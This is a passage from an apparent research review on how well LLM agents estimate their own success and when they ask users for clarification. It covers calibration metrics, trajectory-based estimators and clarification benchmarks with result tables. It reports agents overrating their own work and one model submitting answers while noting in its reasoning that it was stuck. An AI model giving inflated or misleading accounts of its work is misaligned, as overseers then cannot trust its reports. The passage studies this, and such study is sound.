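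Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and the scores they gave themselves had little relation to their results. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the tests, averaging 82.0%, but still consistently overrated itself. It gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs that earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on the tests and usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

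This fits the hard-easy effect, although an agent whose work is nearly perfect has little room to overrate it. On one hard task, rebuilding the PHP interpreter, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both guessed they would score around 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%. An agent can therefore be underconfident on average and still greatly overestimate its score on a task that goes badly.

The experiment can't show whether the newest agents are well calibrated. A score for the quality of the work isn't a probability of success. An agent could correctly predict that it will pass 90% of the tests without knowing how likely it is to pass them all. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also excluded the newest agents in their paper, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, from this experiment.

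### How the question affects the number

All of these estimates are answers to prompts, and the wording affects them. In the bug-finding experiment, which used two prompts on the same finished work, changing the prompt moved the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. That is nearly as large as the 16-point gap between the most and least confident models under the ordinary prompt. A difference of that size between two studies may therefore be due more to their prompts than to their agents.

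Warnings did not remove the models' overconfidence in any of the three experiments. In the single-step test, Barkan and colleagues told the models that failing a task after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". In the multi-step test, they told the agents that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of their estimates, not on their success at the task. The contract prompt included an instruction to treat earlier failures as evidence of overconfidence.

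Small changes in wording can make models hard to compare. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 print a score at the end of the task "from your own sense of effort". They asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how well they had done in a separate message after the work. This change could partly explain why the newer models' results differed.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence without prompting the model to state it, by using the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. Michael and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and two Llama models. The probabilities tended to be higher than the stated confidences and were about as well calibrated or slightly worse. A model that reasons first has often named its answer before the final line, so the probability it assigns to the answer there mostly reflects consistency with what it has already written.

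Requiring a number can also discard doubt that a model expresses in words. Michael and colleagues left out 54 answers in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring them.

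## Confidence at each step and over a whole task

An agent can also state its confidence in each step, for example that a search will find the right page or that an edit will fix a bug. Multiplying these numbers can give a badly wrong estimate of the chance that the whole task succeeds, even if the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated.

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that no calculation based only on an agent's confidence at each step can always give the correct probability of completing the whole task. In their example, one toss decides whether the agent succeeds at each of two steps. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent states 50% for each, so it is calibrated at both. Multiplying the two gives 25% for the whole task. But if both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds 50% of the time, and if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task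 never succeeds. The agent's stated confidences are the same in both cases.

The missing information is how the outcomes are linked. If two steps have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then the chance that both succeed is

$$\Pr(Y_1=1,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For the coin, this is $0.25+0.25\rho$, which gives 50% when $\rho=1$ and 0% when $\rho=-1$. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time would both succeed in 81% of runs if they were independent, but in 85.5% if their correlation were 0.5. Positive correlation is more likely for agents, since a misread file can spoil several later edits. When the correlation is positive, multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimates the task's success rate.

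An exact product does exist, but it uses different probabilities. Let $\lambda_t$ be the chance that step $t$ fails given that every earlier step succeeded, which statisticians call the hazard. The chance that all $T$ steps succeed is

$$R=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t),$$

however the steps depend on each other. When both steps succeed on heads, the second step always succeeds if the first did, so the product is $0.5\times1$.

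Late in a run, even a weak link can separate a step's ordinary success rate $p_t$ from its success rate after a clean start. Lin and colleagues derive the difference:

$$(1-\lambda_t)-p_t=\rho_t\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the chance of reaching step $t$ without an error, and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between success at step $t$ and having made no error before it. Suppose step 20 succeeds in 90% of runs, and 13.5% of runs reach it without an error. With a correlation of just 0.1, the step succeeds in about 97.6% of those error-free runs.

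### Compounding and repair

With a constant hazard of 2% per step, the chance of completing all $T$ steps is $0.98^T$. It is 82% over 10 steps and 67% over 20, drops below half at 35, and reaches 36% at 50. Small calibration errors also compound. An agent that stated 99% confidence at each step would be one point too confident each time, but the product over 50 steps would be 61%, 24 points too high.

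These calculations assume that no failed step can be repaired, so one failure ruins the task. Real agents rerun failed commands and rewrite faulty code. If the agent with the 2% hazard noticed and fixed half its errors without using extra steps, its chance of success over 50 steps would rise from 36% to 61%. The step failure rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether a long run succeeds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point with a three-state model, in which survival over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error and recovers from it.

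Recovery is far from certain. The same paper cites results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop may come from harder tasks, where a first failure is also more likely.

The product stays exact even when the agent repairs its mistakes if a step counts as successful whenever the task can still be completed afterwards. Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can observe whether a step meets this definition while the agent is working, and that estimating it is the same problem as estimating whether the task will succeed.

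It is also hard to establish whether an agent's failure rate stays constant over a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would take to do the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026, Ord concluded that the failure rate instead declines as a task goes on.

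*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish such a decline, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. For example, suppose the hazard is constant within each task, at 1% per step in half of the tasks and 10% in the other half. Among the runs with no error so far, the average hazard still falls from 5.5% at the first step to about 2.2% at step 21, because most runs of the harder tasks have already failed.

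Making a task longer can make its steps harder. In four experiments, Zhao tested two open reasoning models on a task whose steps a program could check individually. When asked for twice as many steps, the models were less accurate on the same first steps. Much of this drop seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Step confidences calibrated on short tasks may therefore be too high on long ones.

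This effect could also explain a result in *Beyond pass@1* (2026). Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks four times as long. If each long task were equivalent to four short tasks with independent outcomes, the model would have succeeded on $0.758^4$, or 33%. Each part probably becomes harder within a longer task. Another model in the same experiment, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before completing even the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. The paper instead attributes Qwen3 30B's shortfall to positively correlated errors, but if each part still succeeded 75.8% of the time, positive correlation would push the figure above 33%.

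### Calibration at checkpoints

Multiplication isn't necessary if the agent estimates the chance of finishing the task directly, and updates that estimate as it works. Lin and colleagues call such an estimate calibrated if, at every step $t$ taken separately,

$$\Pr\bigl(Y=1\mid \hat R(h_t)=r\bigr)=r.$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened up to step $t$, $\hat R(h_t)$ is the estimate made at that point, and $Y$ is the run's final outcome. If an agent states 70% at step 20 in many runs, then 70% of those runs should succeed. This definition doesn't require anyone to judge individual steps, and it allows for the agent correcting earlier mistakes.

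Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to measure calibration at these checkpoints. It pairs every estimate with the final outcome of its run and computes ordinary ECE over all the pairs. Long runs count for more because they contribute more pairs. All the pairs from one run share an outcome, so an analyst computing a confidence interval should resample whole runs rather than single checkpoints.

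TC-ECE pools estimates from early and late checkpoints, which can hide serious calibration errors. For example, suppose an agent gives itself a 60% chance of success at step 5 and again at step 30. All 100 runs reach step 5, and 70 of them eventually succeed. Only 50 are still going at step 30, and 20 of those succeed. Of the 150 estimates, 90 (60%) belong to successful runs, so TC-ECE is zero. But the agent is 10 points underconfident at step 5 and 20 points overconfident at step 30.

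Scoring each step separately avoids this cancellation but leaves little data for the late steps. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, only 15 of 300 runs reached the sixth and last step. Those 15 were also unusual, because a run that lasts that long is often going badly. Only 13% of them succeeded, compared with 77% of the 201 runs that ended at step three.

Because small groups inflate ECE, ECE at the worst step will usually be higher than the pooled ECE, even for a perfectly calibrated agent. Lin and colleagues simulated an agent calibrated at every step, with the same number of checkpoints and the same bins as the real agent. Its ECE at the worst step was typically 2.2 times its pooled ECE, with a 95% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The real agent's ratio was 2.3, which on its own is no evidence of a problem at late steps.

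The signed gap, stated confidence minus success rate, did reveal one. It needs no confidence bins, so it requires fewer runs, and it also shows the direction of the error. The results come from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, answering questions from HotpotQA:

| Step | Runs reaching it | Average stated confidence | Success rate | Gap (points) | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49.0% | 65.7% | −16.6 | −7.2 |
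| 2 | 299 | 63.4% | 65.9% | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| 3 | 256 | 84.2% | 68.0% | +16.3 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 62.4% | 34.5% | +27.8 | +26.3 |
| 5 | 29 | 55.9% | 27.6% | +28.3 | +31.6 |
| 6 | 15 | 45.3% | 13.3% | +32.0 | +41.4 |

The agent began underconfident and ended overconfident. Its stated confidence fell after step three, as the mid-task estimates did in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, but the success rate of the remaining runs fell further. Recalibrating all the estimates with one isotonic curve reduced TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, close to the ideal of zero. However, the curve barely helped at step four and widened the gaps between confidence and success rate at steps five and six, because steps one to three supplied about 90% of the data.

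### Late overconfidence in four models

Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested two smaller open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. An ALFWorld run could last up to 50 steps, and the two models averaged 33.5 and 38.3 steps.

All four models were overconfident at late steps, and more so than at the start. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overconfidence grew from 25 points to 61, though the later figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its TC-ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points underconfident over the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B went from 30 points overconfident to 83.

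The two ALFWorld models also stated their confidence in each action, but made the opposite mistake. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its actions was 31 points too low and Llama-3.1-8B's was 13 points too low. Monitoring only one kind of confidence would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### How strongly errors are linked

ALFWorld includes a planner that can compute the remaining steps to the goal from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen that plan. They then measured the correlation between succeeding at a step and having made no earlier errors. They compared repeated runs of the same game so that differences in difficulty between games couldn't create the correlation.

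With this lenient definition, the correlation was weak: 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.021 for Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval that includes zero for Llama. It rose to 0.395 and 0.265 when only steps that made progress counted as correct. Even the weak correlation made a difference over many steps. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no error, but the observed rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the observed rate was 27%.

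However, overconfidence at each step can outweigh this effect. Lin and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, where a chain succeeded only if all four answers were correct. On mathematics problems answered in one conversation, the product of its stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of its true success rates was 37%, and 42% of chains succeeded. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 47 points, while ignoring the link between answers lowered it by only 5.

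In the ALFWorld runs, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. The models' average confidence in their action at that step was 86% and 84%, respectively. In about 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs with an error and 8% of Llama-3.1-8B's succeeded.

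Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their steps recovering from their errors. That fits the 50-step limit, but harder games would also produce more errors and more failures, and the comparison doesn't control for the game. The published counts also imply that about 22% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs without a wrong step still failed. An agent can fail without making an error, by this definition, if it wanders without ever moving further from the goal.

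### Comparison with the step number

A confidence signal is worth collecting only if it improves on information that is already available. Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a simple model that predicts success from the step number alone:

| Agent and task | TC-ECE, stated confidence | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
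| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number was clearly better than stated confidence on ALFWorld by both measures. On HotpotQA, the differences for Qwen2.5-32B were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence discriminated better than the step number, which had an AUROC of 0.495, but was much worse calibrated. Whether stated confidence or the step number was the better signal therefore depended on the model and the task.

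The step number predicts a run's outcome well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the step limit. The product of step confidences benefits from the same pattern because it shrinks with each step. Its AUROC was 0.732 for Qwen3.5-9B.

This weakens the comparison as evidence against stated confidence. Among runs that have all reached step 20, the step number is the same, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 and it can't help a supervisor decide which runs to stop. Stated confidence might still help, but an AUROC calculated over all steps together can't show whether it does. Even Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.293, far below chance, could arise because its confidence stayed high in the long runs that were failing.

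In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) separates these influences by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, and at the same step. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict at each step whether its run would succeed. On recorded runs from ALFWorld and TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained confidence had AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.72. A baseline using only the step number and output length reached 0.79 and 0.86. When statistically adjusted for those two factors, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.68, so it contained some further information.

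Most of that information seems to be about the task rather than the attempt. When Hathidara trained the agent on live runs, the agent learned to predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task was harder.

### Estimating success from the whole run

An alternative is to ignore what the agent states and calculate its chance of success from a record of the run. Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), the method that Salesforce researchers propose in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote. It summarises them in 48 features:

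- 19 describe how the probabilities change during the run, such as the largest drop from one step to the next.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how unevenly confidence is spread within steps.
- 5 describe the shape of the run, such as the number of steps and the amount of text in each.

HTC combines these features in a logistic model, which is Platt scaling with 48 weighted inputs instead of one. A simple model is suitable because there are few labeled runs. On 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, HTC had lower and more stable errors than neural networks. A reduced version drops features that contribute little and keeps an average of 5 to 23, depending on the benchmark.

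The researchers tested HTC on eight benchmarks with up to 500 runs each, and scored it only on runs they had not used for fitting. The table gives results for SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard expert questions). Temperature scaling, the main method compared with HTC, adjusts the average word probability in the last step with a single fitted number.

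| Method | SimpleQA: ECE / AUROC | GPQA: ECE / AUROC | HLE: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.656 / 0.614 |
| Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
| HTC, reduced | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

HTC's AUROC is higher than that of stated confidence by about 0.10 on SimpleQA and 0.11 on GPQA, so the record of a run contains information beyond stated confidence about whether the run fails.

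The large improvement in ECE on HLE is less impressive. The published scores imply that the agent succeeded on only about 10% of these questions. HTC can learn this low base rate through the constant $b$ that it shares with Platt scaling. Temperature scaling has no such constant, and in its usual form it can't turn a confidence above 50% into one below 50%. HTC's Brier score on HLE was 0.090, which an agent would also get by stating 10% confidence every time. Platt scaling of the stated confidence would have been a fairer comparison.

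The base rate also explains why HTC can fail on new tasks. After fitting on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, its ECE on HLE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 after fitting on HLE itself. Its AUROC barely changed, at 0.645, so HTC still ranked the runs about equally well, but its probabilities reflected the success rate of an easier exam. Moving from SimpleQA to GPQA did more harm because AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629.

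The most ambitious test used GAIA, a benchmark of 165 assistant tasks that require planning and several tools. A version fitted only on the other seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a version fitted on GAIA. But its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686), and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always stating 50% confidence.

HTC's AUROC was 0.843 on runs pooled from seven benchmarks, higher than on any single benchmark. That figure partly measures how well the features separate easy benchmarks from hard ones. Using only the five features that describe the shape of the run gave an AUROC of 0.783.

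HTC can also lose accuracy when developers train the agent further. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted several estimators to a model's runs and then applied them to a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning. On NQ, HTC's AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.675. Three estimators that relied on finer details of the run lost between 24% and 34% of their AUROC, and one fell to 0.491, no better than chance.

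## Whether agents ask for clarification when they need it

Few users ask an agent for a probability, so they are more likely to learn that it is uncertain when it stops to ask a question. A clarification request is a cruder signal than a stated confidence because an agent either asks or doesn't. Analysts can test it in much the same way, by checking whether the agent asks when it needs clarification and proceeds when it doesn't.

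Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and needs an answer from the user on 40 of them:

| | Needs an answer (40 tasks) | Doesn't need one (60 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks (36 tasks) | Useful question: 24 | Unnecessary question: 12 |
| Doesn't ask (64 tasks) | Missed question: 16 | Rightly goes ahead: 48 |

Recall is the share of needed questions that the agent asks, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were needed, here 24 of 36, or 67%. Neither can be calculated from the request rate of 36% alone. An agent that asked on 36 tasks chosen at random would have the same request rate, but a recall of about 36% and a precision of about 40%.

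AUROC also works for a yes-or-no signal. If $r$ is recall and $f$ is the share of tasks needing no answer on which the agent asks anyway, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac12\,(1+r-f),$$

which is 0.70 in the example. Precision depends on how common the need is. If only 10 of the 100 tasks needed an answer and the agent kept the same habits, it would ask 6 useful questions and 18 unnecessary ones. Its AUROC would still be 0.70, but its precision would drop to 25%.

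"Needing an answer" can mean that the instructions omit something, or that the agent would fail without a reply. One often occurs without the other, because an agent can fill a gap by reading files or guessing correctly, and it can fail with complete instructions when the task is too hard for it. The second meaning is the relevant one for judging whether agents ask questions when they would otherwise make errors, but it is harder to observe.

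### What the agent would have done without asking

To check whether an agent needed the clarification it asked for, evaluators can rerun those tasks with asking disabled. The original results can't show this because the replies may have prevented failures. Suppose an agent asks on 30 of 100 tasks and succeeds on 20 of them (67%), while succeeding on 42 of the other 70 (60%). From these results, it seems to ask about the easier tasks. If it succeeds on only 6 of the 30 when it can't ask, it fails 80% of the tasks it asked about and 40% of the rest. Its questions were then a useful sign that it was likely to fail without help, which the original results hid because the replies had prevented many of those failures.

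One rerun per task isn't enough to show whether missing information matters, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran agents several times on tasks with one or two pieces of information removed. They call a gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if some succeeded and the results varied, and "benign" if agents reliably succeeded anyway. They also used a language model to discard versions that had become different tasks. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a complete request for all users.

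One study produced 233 incomplete versions of 13 office tasks and discarded 18. In 69 of the remaining 215, an agent succeeded at least once without the missing information, so assuming that every gap in the instructions required a question would have overstated how often agents needed to ask.

The labels are still rough, because an agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts will fail three in a row 34% of the time. Even with complete instructions, the models solved only 54 to 69% of the office tasks in at least one of three attempts, so some "outcome-critical" failures probably had causes other than missing information.

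Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that disabling questions may also change how an agent plans, if it knows it can't ask. One way around this would be to let the agent ask but answer every question by telling it to use its own judgment.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks, each with three to five hidden "blockers", which are gaps that prevent the agent from completing the task correctly. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

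Half the tasks are software changes from SWE-bench Pro, and half require a SQL database query. Agents usually discover the blockers only by working on a task. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks with its usual tools, but only 11% when it could read just the task description.

The agent sends its questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. Behind the tool, a language model compares each question with the list of blockers. It returns the missing information if the question targets one of them, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". If $Q$ is the set of questions asked, $Q_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant ones, $B$ the blockers and $B_{\text{addr}}$ those the agent resolves, then

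$$\text{precision}=\frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|},\qquad \text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and resolve one blocker each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is $2\times0.08\times0.80/0.88$, or 14.5%. The arithmetic mean would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

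The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with the option to ask for it:

| Model and task type | Solved, full information | Solved, able to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
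| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The GPT models asked too few questions on both the SQL and software tasks, though over half of the questions they asked were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro found most of the SQL blockers but also asked many irrelevant questions. No model found more than 36.2% of the blockers on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know enough general engineering practice to guess confidently on the software tasks, while a gap in an unfamiliar database is easier to notice.

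Agents overlook individual blockers less often than the fall in solved tasks suggests, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four blockers would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would find all four at least once on 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 solved.

An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may still have noticed the problem. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort over 3,600 failed runs into failures of tool use, logic and "alignment". In 45% of its alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models mostly proceeded from wrong beliefs without detecting a gap. A supervisor could sometimes distinguish these cases by reading the agent's reasoning, but not by seeing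 only the questions it asked.

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the run, it gained up to one more point, in proportion to the share of blockers it had found. In a summary of *HiL-Bench*, they report that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training only on SQL tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa.

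They conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve alone. The rise in precision supports this, since a model that just asked more often would have wasted more questions. But every task in training and in the test contained blockers, so the model had no complete tasks from which to learn when to ask nothing. In a training task with four blockers, finding a new one was worth 0.55 points in total, so asking a question raised the expected score if it had more than about a 15% chance of finding one.

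### Complete and incomplete instructions

*AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covered all four cases in the opening table by including complete tasks. GPT-4o shortened 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Each agent received either the full or the shortened issue and could ask a simulated user for more information. A neutral prompt mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while a strong prompt called questions critical to success.

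| Model | Asked, neutral prompt: incomplete / complete | Asked, strong prompt: incomplete / complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's questions distinguished incomplete instructions from complete ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.90. Llama 3.1 70B asked even more often, but it asked about complete issues nearly as often as incomplete ones, so its questions were of little use for identifying missing information despite their high recall. The strong prompt made Deepseek-v2 ask much less, so encouraging a model to ask questions doesn't always make it ask more.

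Qwen 3 Coder never asked for clarification when asking was optional. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions in a separate experiment, it asked six per task on average and got more information from the user than any other model. All six models solved significantly more incomplete tasks when they had to ask. An agent that doesn't ask for clarification may therefore still be able to ask good questions.

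The models had an easier job here than in HiL-Bench. The shortened issues lacked code snippets and error messages, so a model could recognise a brief request without working out what was missing. The test also counted only questions asked in the first three turns, which excludes doubts that arise after the agent has explored the code. Agents also don't always fail incomplete issues. Qwen 3 Coder, for instance, solved some by correctly filling the gaps from its own knowledge.

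### The task, the user and the software

Request rates also vary with the task and the test set-up, even for the same model. The first three columns of rates below come from Pu and colleagues, who tested models on tool use (MCP-Atlas), office tasks (TheAgentCompany) and software changes (SWE-bench Pro). The last column comes from Gulati and colleagues, who gave each model 100 runs spread over seven office tasks with missing information and let it decide whether to ask.

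| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-bench Pro | TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 0% |

The ordering is nearly the same across tests, but the rates vary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification in 79% of runs in one test with office tasks and 23% in the other, even though the second test drew its tasks from the first. Differences in task selection and set-up could both contribute. A change in either would be enough to mislead someone comparing request rates over time.

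The models' asking rates differed between benchmarks partly because they needed clarification more on one than the other. Without asking, they solved 69 to 79% of the incomplete software tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 39 to 47% of the incomplete tool-use tasks. Still, asking frequently on the software tasks raised GPT-5.2's success from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked few questions and did not improve, staying at 79%, compared with 96% on the original, complete tasks.

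Pu and colleagues then changed only what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. Over the same 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was a busy executive who should not be disturbed. How often it asked still depended partly on need. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy, though this comparison changes both the type of gap and the user's availability.

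How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees and runs the actions it chooses. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on 48 tasks, with one complete and six incomplete versions of each task. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, but in only 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three. Average request rates varied more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9 points). That result depends heavily on NullClaw, since the other harnesses differed by only about two points.

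Nobody answered the agents' requests in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced each requesting run's outcome with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. If $C$ is 1 for a run with a request and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the run's outcome and $F$ is that average, the estimated gain is

$$g=\mathbb{E}\bigl[C\,(F-J)\bigr].$$

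This reverses the rerun method by estimating what would have happened with an answer instead of without one. It optimistically assumes that the user's reply would restore all the missing information.

When the goal was missing, the estimate raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing, such as a ban on opening protected material, the success rate rose only from 0% to 3.2%. Agents with complete instructions succeeded 76.5% of the time, so these gains imply that agents asked for clarification in roughly a third of the runs with a missing goal and about 4% of those with a missing constraint. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of the runs with a missing constraint, and they violated that constraint in every run they finished.

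An agent has no reason to doubt its actions when nothing hints at the rule it is breaking. If "need" means that the agent would fail without an answer, these failures lower its recall, but better judgment of its own uncertainty wouldn't have prevented many of them.

### When the question comes

An agent that asks the right question may still ask it too late. Gulati and colleagues disabled asking and supplied the missing information themselves at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through a run, in a message that read like a user's afterthought. They measured progress against the number of actions the agent took with complete instructions. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts:

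| Missing information and benchmark | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

"Input" here means which data or file to use. On MCP-Atlas, where runs took only 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal at the halfway point was barely better than never learning it. By then, an agent that has chosen the wrong tools has little time left to start again. On the software tasks, learning the goal still helped near the end of a run.

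Gulati and colleagues' results mostly contradict their claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than none. On SWE-bench Pro, agents did better when they received any of the four kinds of information tested 90% of the way through than when they never received it. The clearest case of harm is the 25% result for late input on MCP-Atlas, which is based on 28 combinations of model and task. On TheAgentCompany, success rates were too low to show much about timing.

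In the 300 runs where agents could ask freely, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. Nearly three quarters of first questions fell between 25% and 50%. Silence early in a run is therefore not a reliable sign of confidence, and by the time an agent asks, it may have done much of the work on a wrong assumption.

GPT-5.2 asked questions earlier and more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer of its runs (3% versus 11%). The quality of their questions might explain this gap, but so might any other difference between the two models.

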